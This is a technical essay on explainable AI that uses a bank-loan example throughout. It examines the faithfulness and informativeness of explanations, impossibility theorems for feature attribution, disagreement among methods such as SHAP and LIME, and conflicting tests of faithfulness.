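A false explanation can still help a user achieve her goal. Suppose a bank tells a loan applicant that it lends only to people with an adequate income, a long credit history and no recent move. The bank does lend to people who have recently moved, so the explanation is false, but she will get the loan if she follows it. She may also have stayed in the same flat for a year unnecessarily, which a test that counted only successful applications would miss.

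Alice's case is more troublesome because Bob's explanation was accurate, and it worked when she acted on it. But it didn't help her challenge a lender that treated women differently, which she didn't know she needed to do. Users can't be the only judges of what they need to know, because some of their needs depend on facts that the explanation leaves out.

So an explanation must still be faithful, and the user's task determines which true statements about the model the user needs and how much detail they can do without. For example, "removing your recent move would lower your score" and "improving your income and history would get you the loan" are both true, so faithfulness alone doesn't determine which one to give. Establishing that such statements are true of a model too large to check is a separate problem.

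### Is testing enough?

A more radical view is that people may not need explanations at all if a model works. Lipton observes that if trusting a model means being confident that it performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability "would serve no purpose". People rely on one another in much the same way. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain, and the reasons she gives may not describe how she decided.

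Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system doesn't need to explain its outputs if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in real use. For example, programs that sort letters by postcode or help aircraft avoid collisions work without giving explanations. The experiments described above support this argument, because explanations often failed to help people catch a model's errors, whereas testing measures those errors directly.

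Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations become necessary when a problem is incompletely stated, meaning that something important is missing from what the model optimises and what its developers can test. Such incompleteness is different from ordinary uncertainty. A bank that has tested its model on only a few hundred loans can calculate how far its error rate might be off, but not the effect of a kind of unfairness that nobody thought to look for.

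Lipton describes a model that shows how good test results can mislead. It predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death, and its predictions were lower for patients with asthma, presumably because doctors had treated them more aggressively and more of them had survived. The predictions fitted the records, but a hospital that used them to decide who needed urgent care might have given asthma patients less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Someone who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk could have asked why before any patient was harmed. A trial in real use might also have revealed the problem, but only after some patients had gone without that treatment.

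The bank has a similar gap in its evidence. It can count how many approved applicants fail to repay, but it doesn't find out whether those it refused would have repaid. Unless it lends to some of them as an experiment, it can't fully test its refusals, which are the decisions applicants are most likely to question.

Testing can justify the bank's decision to use the model. In a stable setting with measurable outcomes, that may be all the bank needs, apart from any legal duty to give reasons. But the applicant can't use an error rate for 10,000 applicants to work out which of her circumstances to change, or whether the bank has recorded her income correctly.

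## Can a short explanation be informative about a complex model?

The applicant can trust the advice to improve both her income and her credit history because anyone can check it against the eight rows of the loan table. Nobody can check a table of a million rows that way, so she would have to rely on a short explanation of a larger model for information about rows she will never see. People who approximate models from the outside think a few numbers can provide that information. Rudin, who argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, is much less confident in them. Several theorems are relevant to this dispute, but they settle less of it than the titles of the papers suggest.

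### More models than descriptions

A decision rule based on three yes/no facts about an applicant must assign a yes or no to each of eight kinds of applicant. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, so 8 bits, the space a computer usually needs for one letter, are enough to identify any of them. In general, n yes/no facts allow 2^(2ⁿ) rules, and identifying an arbitrary one takes 2ⁿ bits. For 20 facts, that is 1,048,576 bits, or about 44 pages of 3,000 characters each.

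A one-page explanation contains at most 24,000 bits, so there are fewer than 2^24,001 possible pages. Each page can describe at most one rule exactly, so almost all of the 2^1,048,576 rules have no exact one-page description. Writing in a different language would change which rules fit on a page, but the same limit on their number would apply.

Most rules also have no good one-page approximation. Tossing a coin for each kind of applicant would get about half of the decisions right, and for all but a tiny fraction of rules, no page can get more than 59% right. The chance that a given page does better than 59% on a random rule is so small that, even among 2^24,001 pages, there is almost never one that does.

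Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, puts Rudin's argument in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. His central theorem is that an explanation shorter than the shortest program for the model must differ from the model for some input. The proof is short, since an explanation that always matched the model would itself be a shorter program for it. The theorem makes Rudin's argument precise, but it doesn't show how often the explanation is wrong.

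Rao's proof shows that for nearly all yes/no functions of n inputs, every explanation of up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits, or eight pages for 20 inputs, is wrong for at least a quarter of the input combinations. He claims the same for explanations of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits, but this is incorrect. An explanation within that limit could list 60% of the outputs and give the more common answer for the rest, which would make it wrong at most 20% of the time. Another of his theorems gives a minimum error for functions with a limited slope, but it fails for constant functions, which a one-line program can describe perfectly. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the counting argument doesn't depend on these theorems.

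The usual reply to the counting argument is that trained models are not arbitrary functions. Most of the rules in the count look like lists of coin tosses, and a model that followed one could not predict anything about new applicants. A trained model can also be described by its parameters. Describing a network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each takes about 32,000 bits, or 3% of the length of the table for 20 facts. Even if the bank added 17 irrelevant questions to its form, "refuse if income is low or history is short" would still describe every decision.

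This reply shows only that a short account may exist. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can be described in 16 billion bits, but a much shorter description may or may not exist. Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee one. Rao describes a smooth function by dividing its input space into a grid and recording one output per cell. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, the slope never exceeds 1 and errors of up to 0.1 are acceptable, the grid needs 729 cells for three features and about a trillion for ten. Some smooth functions have far shorter descriptions, so the grid gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

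Researchers therefore need to measure how much a readable account captures for each model, as Selbæk and Hammer did with curves built from SHAP values. Besides, the applicant isn't asking for a description of the whole model.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask for less than a full description. They want to know whether an explanation of one output tells people anything about the model that the output had not already told them. Their definition compares two sets of functions:

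- the functions that the model could be, given what the person already knows and the output for this input
- the functions in that first set for which the explanation would also be correct

If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial. "You scored 0.9 because the model gave you 0.9" is perfectly faithful but trivial. A reason that a clerk makes up from the application form without consulting the model is also trivial.

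An informative explanation has to lower the Rademacher complexity of the set of functions the model could be, which measures how well functions in that set can fit random labels. Excluding a few odd functions is not enough. Computing the complexity involves picking n inputs at random, labeling each +1 or −1 by coin toss, finding the function in the set whose outputs best match the labels, and averaging the quality of that match over many repetitions. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels scores 1, while a set with a single function scores 0 because that function matches random labels no better than chance.

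Suppose the applicant knows nothing about the bank's decision rule, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. With n = 1, the complexity is the share of the eight kinds for which the applicant still can't tell what the decision would be.

| What she has learned | Rules still possible | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 1 |
| The bank refused her | 128 | 0.875 |
| Also, correcting both income and history would have got her the loan | 64 | 0.75 |
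| Also, no single change would have been enough | 8 | 0.375 |

All of the added statements are informative here. With 20 facts, though, there are 1,048,576 kinds of applicant. Learning the outcome of one alternative application would settle only one more of them, so the complexity would fall by less than a millionth. If the facts were continuous amounts, such as income, one alternative would make up no measurable share of the possibilities, and the complexity might not fall at all.

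### A slope at one point

The simplest case is a gradient explanation, which gives the slope of the model's output at the person's own input. Suppose a bank's model depends only on income. An applicant who earns $30,000 scores 0.70, and the bank tells her that at this income the score falls by 0.01 for each extra thousand dollars. These three models would all give her that score and that explanation:

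| Income | Straight line | Flexible model 1 | Flexible model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| $31,000 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| $40,000 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| $60,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If she knows that the model is a straight line, she can work out every score. Otherwise she can't work out any of them, because the model could have the form

score = 0.70 − 0.01(x − 30) + (x − 30)² × q(x)

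where x is income in thousands and q is any smooth function. At x = 30, the last term is zero and so is its slope, so q affects neither the score nor the explanation. Everywhere else, q can produce any score. To get 0.20 at $31,000, for example, q(31) has to be −0.49.

She can draw conclusions again if she knows how quickly the score's slope can change. Suppose it can change by at most 0.001 for each thousand dollars of income. Then at an income of x thousand dollars, the score is within 0.0005 × (x − 30)² of the straight line. At $40,000 it must be between 0.55 and 0.65, so a raise to that level would not get her the loan. At $60,000 it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85, so she can't tell whether a raise to that level would get her the loan.

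A limit on the slope alone is not enough. If she knows only that the slope never exceeds 0.05 per thousand dollars in either direction, the score at $31,000 lies between 0.65 and 0.75. Learning the slope at $30,000 doesn't narrow that range, because the slope could be different at $30,001.

A gradient can also fail to explain a model whose overall shape is simple. The function 1 − 0.01x + 0.001 sin(1000x) stays within 0.001 of a straight line, but its slope varies between −1.01 and 0.99.

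### Which explanations are informative

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several methods, including anchors. An anchor is an if-then rule that covers the person's case, such as "if income is below $35,000 and the credit history is under two years, refuse". An anchor is perfect if everyone it covers gets the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
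|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | | a decision tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any differentiable function | a tree of limited depth |
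| Nearest counterfactual | | a tree of any depth, or any differentiable function |

The result is least obvious for SHAP, which uses the model's outputs for many other inputs. But the version researchers usually compute depends only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If features such as income are continuous, hardly anyone shares her exact values. A deep enough tree can handle those few inputs separately, so her SHAP values leave open the tree's outputs for any list of other people.

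Limiting the tree's depth helps because it limits the number of end points. A tree of depth three has at most eight. If one must give the right output for the applicant, seven remain for everyone else. If another must agree with a counterfactual, six remain, so the tree can no longer fit some sets of labels.

SHAP is exactly right for additive models, but it can still be uninformative about them. Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative when these models' curves can have any number of steps. The applicant learns what her own income contributes but not what a different income would.

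SHAP can also be uninformative when features always occur together, as low income and short history do in the bank's past files. If the model's outputs change only for made-up people with just one of the two, the SHAP values can change even though no real borrower is affected. Günther and colleagues prove a result of this kind for two features that are always equal.

Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals are informative because they cover a whole region of inputs. If the nearest input with a different decision is a certain distance from the applicant, everyone closer than that gets the same decision as the applicant. The paper's original title, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, was too strong for this reason, and the new title drops the claim.

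Another way to cover a region is to guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly between similar inputs. This guarantee makes gradient explanations informative for any differentiable function with a limited slope.

Guarantees like these are hard to provide. According to Günther and colleagues, practical counterfactual software searches for a nearby case with a different decision but never guarantees that it is the nearest. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan et al., 2026) shows that even highly simplified versions of explanations with provable guarantees are NP-hard to compute for single outputs, so no known method is fast in every case.

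### Attributions that do no better than guessing

A second group of theorems addresses the narrower question of whether people can use feature attributions to predict what would happen if one feature changed slightly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that many attributions can't reliably support such predictions. A version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

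Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness, also called the efficiency axiom, means that the attributions add up to the whole gap. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

Three models that use only income show how such methods can fail. The reference is someone who earns $60,000, so income's attribution is the applicant's score minus that person's score.

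| Model | Score at $30,000 | Score at $35,000 | Score at $60,000 | Income's attribution | Effect of a $5,000 raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | score falls by 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | score rises by 0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | score falls by 0.1 |

A raise has opposite effects in models A and B, even though their attributions are the same. Models A and C respond to the raise in the same way, but their attributions differ, and model C's gives income no credit even though income matters. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. Shapley values close to zero don't imply that the criteria had no effect.

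The theorem treats the applicant's question as a statistical test. She has some rule for reading attributions, such as "if income's attribution is positive, a raise will lower my score". The test measures how often the rule is right for models in which a raise lowers the score, and how often it is right for models in which a raise increases it. If each rate is taken for the model where the rule does worst, the two can never add up to more than 100%, which she could get by tossing a coin (50% for each).

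This depends on several assumptions. The feature must have more than a few possible values, which excludes the yes/no facts in the loan table. The reference must include cases outside the small range of changes the person is asking about. The model must come from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The person must also know nothing else about the model or its training that would rule out the awkward cases.

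The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result, saying that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction for at least a quarter of the curves in a simple family. As stated, this result needs an extra condition, such as a reference population whose average is zero. For the curves ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a single reference at 0.8, the sign would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

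Their experiments are better evidence about typical models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions could predict which way the output would move and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, perhaps because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. On images, every method performed close to random guessing, although this was a severe test because each feature was a single pixel.

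*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) also finds that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect which features matter locally, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact.

SHAP values can still be correct despite these results, because they compare the applicant with a reference rather than measure the effect of a small raise. Gradients correctly describe that effect if the raise is small enough, and running the model shows the effect of larger ones. Suppose the slope of the loan score never exceeds 0.05 per thousand dollars, and the applicant wants to know whether any raise of up to $10,000 would change her score by 0.1 or more. Five queries, at $32,000, $34,000 and so on up to $40,000, are enough to detect any such change. The number of queries needed rises quickly when many features can change together. In an example by Bilodeau and colleagues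 with ten features, detecting a change of 1% in the output with 90% reliability takes about 20,000 queries.

Another impossibility result concerns ranking features across several models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, the rules "refuse if L" and "refuse if H" both fit the bank's files. A faithful ranking puts income first for one rule and history first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, so it must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features unranked. The paper is a preprint, but a computer has checked the four-line proof of this central result. The applicant can do without stability because only one model refused her.

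### When one fact is enough

One objection to the work by Günther and colleagues is that the applicant may want a fact about her own case, such as "With $10,000 more income, you would have got the loan", rather than a smaller set of functions the model could be. That fact counts as uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but she would probably be glad to know it.

Günther and colleagues reply that nobody can formally judge an explanation method by looking at each explanation in isolation. Every practical local method computes its explanation from the model's behaviour on other inputs, so a correct explanation must restrict what that behaviour can be. This is a good reply for attributions. Income's SHAP value of 0.333 depends on the model's outputs for other combinations of facts as well as the applicant's own. If she can conclude nothing about those other outputs,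 it is hard to see how she could use the number.

The reply is weaker for counterfactuals. An extra $10,000 would have got her the loan however the rest of the model behaves, but strictly, this covers only someone with exactly that income and no other changes. If her raise is $10,400, she has to assume that the extra $400 does no harm. Most people would make this assumption without noticing, and it is the kind of background knowledge that the definition requires. The bank could justify the assumption by training a model in which a higher income never increases the refusal score. One counterfactual would then also cover every larger raise.

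The definition also ignores some useful information. Suppose an anchor is right for 95% of the people it covers. A deep enough tree could still give any combination of decisions to any finite list of those people, so the complexity doesn't fall and the anchor counts as uninformative. Yet a randomly chosen person in that group has a 95% chance of being refused. SHAP values similarly give information about the model's average output. If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common and serve as the reference, the applicant's SHAP values add up to 0.275, and subtracting this from her score of 0.9 gives the average score, 0.625. So Günther and colleagues go too far when they write that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from such explanations. The theorems show that someone who knows nothing else about the model can't rule out either decision for any other particular person.

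By the same definition, no explanation is informative to someone who already has the whole model, because there are no other functions left to exclude. A person looking at the loan table would learn nothing about its outputs from "refuse if income is low or history is short", but might understand the table much better. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are usually in this position. They start with every parameter but lack understanding of the model, which the definition doesn't measure.

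Collecting more explanations doesn't necessarily help, because a flexible enough function can match any finite number of gradient explanations and still behave in any way elsewhere. But it can help expose a provider who makes explanations up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study auditors and groups of users who pool decisions and explanations to check them for consistency, and prove limits on how many queries this takes.

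People seldom start by assuming that a model could be any function. That may be why the short explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested improved predictions of language models' answers, even though nobody has shown that those models belong to any of the simple classes in the theorems. The predictors were language models themselves, so they presumably already had good information about how such models tend to answer, and a few sentences could add to it. An applicant who has never seen the bank's model has much less information about how it is likely to behave.

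Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations are suitable for auditing or regulation, including under the EU's AI Act, unless the developer guarantees that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable. A function can be simple enough for an explanation to be informative but still too complex to read, so this requirement does not by itself support Rudin's case for using simple models. Günther and colleagues cite accurate image classifiers with low curvature, which nobody could read as a list of rules. A bank could likewise limit how sharply its model's score can bend and publish the limit along with each gradient. How strict the limit would have to be is an open question, because the definition shows only whether an explanation is informative, not how much information it carries.

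## Can faithfulness be measured when the right explanation is unknown?

An explanation that narrows down what the model could be is useful only if it is correct, which is hard to check. The bank can check its model's predictions by waiting to see who repays. If 50 of 1,000 approved borrowers default, it knows how often a low refusal score was misleading. But no later event will show whether the applicant scored 0.9 because of low income.

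Some tests use human judgement instead. For images, they check whether the brightest point of a heat map falls inside a box someone drew around the object. For text, they check whether the highlighted words match the ones people marked as evidence. Sarpong and Commey object that this confuses plausibility with faithfulness. If a classifier recognises cows by the meadow behind them, a heat map that marks the cow would pass the test even though it is wrong about the model.

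Knowing everything about the model isn't enough to determine the right explanation either, as the loan table showed. Researchers have therefore compared explanation methods with one another and devised tests that don't require knowing the right explanation.

### Six methods and one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods give conflicting explanations. Nearly all thought that the numerical values of attributions from different methods could not be compared. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, with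 a bankruptcy counting towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists ÷ k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if its position and sign both match. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. Rank correlation compares the whole order, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

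For the loan applicant, SHAP assigns 0.333 each to income and history and 0.133 to the move, while the narrowest LIME fit assigns them 0.07, 0.07 and 0.20. Their top two features have one in common, so feature agreement is 0.5. Both methods rank income and history equally, but SHAP ranks them above the move and LIME ranks them below it, so pairwise rank agreement is 1/3.

The researchers then applied six methods to models for tables, text and images. One model was a neural network trained to reproduce the COMPAS risk categories of 4,937 defendants from seven features each. For ten of the fifteen pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Feature agreement for the top five was somewhat higher, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because two random lists of five features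 out of seven would share 71% of their features on average.

Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. Among the top eleven words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score patches, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score pixels.

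To see how people choose between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry. Participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of responses, but this doesn't show how common disagreement is, because the researchers had picked the examples to cover various levels of it. When explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option. In 86% of responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

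### Different answers or different questions?

More recently, Sarpong and Commey, among others, have replied that many of these methods don't contradict each other, because they compute different quantities. The COMPAS results fit this reply well. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. Han and colleagues classify the methods the same way, by how they alter the input.

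*GRANITE* (2026) includes the reply in its definition of disagreement, which assumes that both explanations are of the same type, for instance that both explain one output and score single features. Any remaining difference must then come from how the methods fill in missing features or how they count interactions. Explanations can conflict even without interactions, as the two versions of SHAP did for the rule "refuse if income is low".

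A single method can also give different explanations when its settings change. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments with Integrated Gradients by Sturmfels and colleagues, in which changing the reference from zero to the average could reverse the sign of most attributions for the same model and input. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from radar images, describes a method that covers part of a picture with a grey square and records how the output changes. The heat map shifts when the square gets bigger. Areas that already match the covering colour can get low scores even if they matter, because covering a grey roof with a grey square changes very little.

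Sarpong and Commey argue that this sensitivity is a fault only when researchers leave their reference unstated or claim that their result is the only correct one. Otherwise, the attribution should change because the question has changed.

Much of the disagreement between explanation methods arises because they calculate different quantities. SHAP and LIME disagree about the loan applicant even though both calculations are correct. But this doesn't tell her which quantity she needs, and data scientists who run several methods on one prediction seem to expect a common answer. Some methods may also be wrong. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, and suspected that methods produce different false explanations when models are complex. Telling whether a method is wrong or is measuring a different quantity requires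 some test of faithfulness.

### The tests disagree too

Two popular tests remove features and look at the score. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in 2020 for rationales, which are explanations that name the part of the input that mattered:

sufficiency = score for the full input − score with only the named features

comprehensiveness = score for the full input − score without the named features

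Sufficiency is how much the score falls when only the named features are kept. Lower is better, because the score should fall little if those features are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the named features are removed, so a higher value is better if the score depends on them. For the loan applicant, who scores 0.9, removing a fact again means setting it to its favourable value.

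| Facts named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Recent move | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Low income and short history | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Low income and recent move | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

"Low income" scores better than "recent move" on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The two tests conflict in the same way over explanations that name two facts. For example, "low income and recent move" has perfect sufficiency, but the bank would still refuse her if she corrected both. An explanation that named all three facts would get the best possible scores, 0 for sufficiency and 0.8 for comprehensiveness, so only explanations of the same length can be compared fairly.

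Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a test for attributions:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

In the loan example, the predicted change is the sum of the attributions for the facts removed, and the actual change is the resulting fall in the applicant's score. A lower result is better, but the result depends on which removals go into the average. Removing one fact at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.2, and someone could use these three numbers as attributions instead of the SHAP values.

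| Removals in the average | Infidelity of 0, 0, 0.2 | Infidelity of the SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| One fact at a time | 0 | 0.076 |
| Every combination of facts | 0.143 | 0.055 |

So infidelity can favour either explanation, depending on which alterations are chosen. According to Sarpong and Commey, Yeh and colleagues derived a formula for the attributions with the lowest infidelity for any given choice of alterations. When the alterations are every combination of facts, these attributions are 0.275, 0.275 and 0.075, with an infidelity of 0.044. Rawal and colleagues similarly complain that other tests which alter the input can be set up to give SHAP or LIME a perfect score.

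*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three tests of faithfulness, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, can all conflict at once. The paper constructs a model with four yes/no features and three explanations of one output, and each test ranks a different explanation first. Switching on a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict doesn't require the model to behave strangely.

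Conflicts also occur with real models. Sarpong and Commey describe a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one test often ranked lowest on another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* observes that people who turn to benchmarks for help choosing an explanation method must then choose between the benchmarks' metrics.

### A requirement with parts left open

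Shanklin and colleagues explain these conflicts by breaking each test into three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine the judgements into a single number. They rewrote eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table shows four of the eight.

| Test | Inputs compared with the original | Judgement | Combination |
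|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The input with only the named features | The score should stay high | None, as there is one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | The score should fall | None, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | Many altered inputs | The predicted change should equal the actual change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random groups of features replaced | Larger predicted changes should go with larger actual ones | Correlation |

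Changing any of the three can change the result. For example, doubling every SHAP value would not affect the correlation, which ignores scale, but it would raise the SHAP values' infidelity in both rows of the earlier table.

Shanklin and colleagues think the eight tests of faithfulness conflict because they check different claims about how the model behaves. They reject two other possible causes. The tests don't reflect rival ideas of faithfulness, of the kind people have about fairness, because all eight are based on the idea that an explanation should make a correct claim about the model's behavior. Measurement error can't be the cause either, because each rewritten test reproduces the original's ranking exactly. On this account, faithfulness is a single requirement that is incomplete until someone says what the explanation claims.

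In the applicant's case, "low income" could mean that her income alone was enough for a refusal. That is true, since someone with a low income and no other problem scores 0.7. It could also mean that she would have got the loan with an adequate income, which is false. Sufficiency is closer to a test of the first meaning, and comprehensiveness to a test of the second. Once someone says which meaning they intend, the table is enough to check whether the explanation is true.

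Jacovi and Goldberg, whom Shanklin and colleagues credit with a similar diagnosis, had earlier called the usual requirement "vague and incomplete". They proposed that an explanation should be faithful to the chain of causes that people read into it. Shanklin and colleagues instead base the requirement on the explanation's setting, including its form, the rules about what it must disclose and the purposes it serves. They apply this approach to the notices that American lenders send when they refuse credit.

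This is the most convincing account of why the tests conflict, but it covers only attributions and rationales, and it assumes that faithfulness concerns how scores respond to changes in the input. Someone who wants to know whether the bank's program checked income or history first would reject that assumption, because the program would respond identically in either case. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such rival conceptions of faithfulness could exist. Several accounts can also pass the same test in research on circuits inside networks, and there the dispute may be about the concept after all.

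A lender free to choose its test could also try several and report the one its explanations pass, much as it could pick a criterion for counterfactuals after seeing the results. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the three choices and the reasons for them, which would at least make this abuse easier to notice.

### Scrambling the model and planting a reason

Even without knowing the right explanation, researchers can sometimes show that a method is wrong. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such checks, which Sarpong and Commey describe. One replaces the model's parameters with random values, and the other trains the model on examples with shuffled labels. Both change what the model does, so the explanations should change too, and a method whose explanations stay the same can't have been explaining the model.

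Two methods for producing heat maps, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the check with random parameters, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad passed. This matters because the methods that failed can produce convincing pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the idea behind the check to other kinds of explanation by using untrained networks as a comparison.

Passing the test shows much less than failing it. A program could turn the loan model's parameters into a random number and use it to pick one of the three facts. Its answer would usually change when the model changed, so it could pass even though its answer would convey nothing about why the bank refused anyone.

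Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by creating a case in which they know part of the right explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text classifiers in which Bastings and colleagues add a word to the training examples that reveals the correct label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether explanation methods rank that word among the most important. The hint test for language models follows the same logic.

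*Feature salience* (2026) did something similar with watermarks on images. In one setting the watermark was informative about the label during training, and in another it was not. A faithful method should give the watermark much more importance in the first setting, but the difference between the settings explained at most 3% of the variation in the importance that methods gave it. The feature's visual prominence mattered most. When the researchers inverted the colour encoding, most methods gave watermarked areas less importance instead of more.

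This result should worry anyone who uses heat maps to look for shortcuts. But planted reasons are usually simpler than the reasons people want to find. If the bank altered its training files to show that everyone who applied on a Monday defaulted, and the model learned to refuse Monday applicants, a good explanation of such a refusal would mention Monday. A method could pass this test and still give a misleading explanation for the applicant who would have been refused on either of two facts alone. Planting two sufficient reasons would be more realistic, but researchers would again have to decide what the right explanation was.

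### Removing features and retraining

Another problem with tests like comprehensiveness is that removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. If half the pixels in a photograph are blacked out, a classifier's score may fall whichever pixels are missing. The fall could then reflect how unusual the picture is rather than how important those pixels are.

Hooker and colleagues tried to fix this in 2019 with a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Sarpong and Commey describe the steps:

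1. Use the explanation method to rank the features of each example.
2. Remove the highest-ranked ones, say the top 10%, from every example.
3. Train a new model on what is left.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after removing 10% at random.

If the method found important features, a model retrained without them should lose considerably more accuracy than one retrained after random removal. A companion test keeps only the highest-ranked features and checks whether a new model can still learn from them. In both tests, the new models train on incomplete examples, so such examples are no longer unlike their training data. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, although the computation needed for repeated training has limited it to small experiments. Krishna and colleagues add that people often need explanations for models they cannot retrain.

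A deeper weakness is that a correct explanation can fail the test when two features always occur together, as low income and short credit history do in the bank's 1,000 files. Suppose the bank's model follows the rule "refuse if income is low", so income is the correct explanation of any refusal. If researchers remove income from the files and retrain, the new model can use credit history instead and make the same decisions, so accuracy doesn't fall.

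Retraining showed whether the files contain the same information without income, which is a question about the data. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their account for a related reason: it changes the model instead of testing a fixed one. ROAR is better suited to scientists who want to learn which measurements carry information about a disease than to an applicant who wants to know about the bank's model.

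### Predicting new outputs

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps predict new outputs. Mayne and colleagues used this test on language models' explanations of themselves, and Schirris and colleagues applied it to the colorectal cancer model.

Schirris and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 132 small images of tissue. They then gave it each description with an explanation of the cancer model and asked it to predict whether the model's risk score would be high or low. They compared the plausible explanation they had drawn from earlier analyses with a crude one, in which tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it. As controls, they used a reversed version of the crude explanation and an irrelevant explanation about cows and camels. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

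| Explanation | All 132 images | 29 images with extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Crude | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Crude, reversed | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Cows and camels | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The test could clearly distinguish a reasonable explanation from a reversed one. It also gives a number that people can try to improve without first defining the right explanation. But the detailed explanation did no better than the crude one on the full set. Schirris and colleagues suspect that sorting scores into only high and low hid the difference. GPT-4o may also have misread some of the tissue, which would lower the score of even a good explanation. The figures for the extreme images are uncertain by about 0.1, which is why even cows and camels appeared to help slightly.

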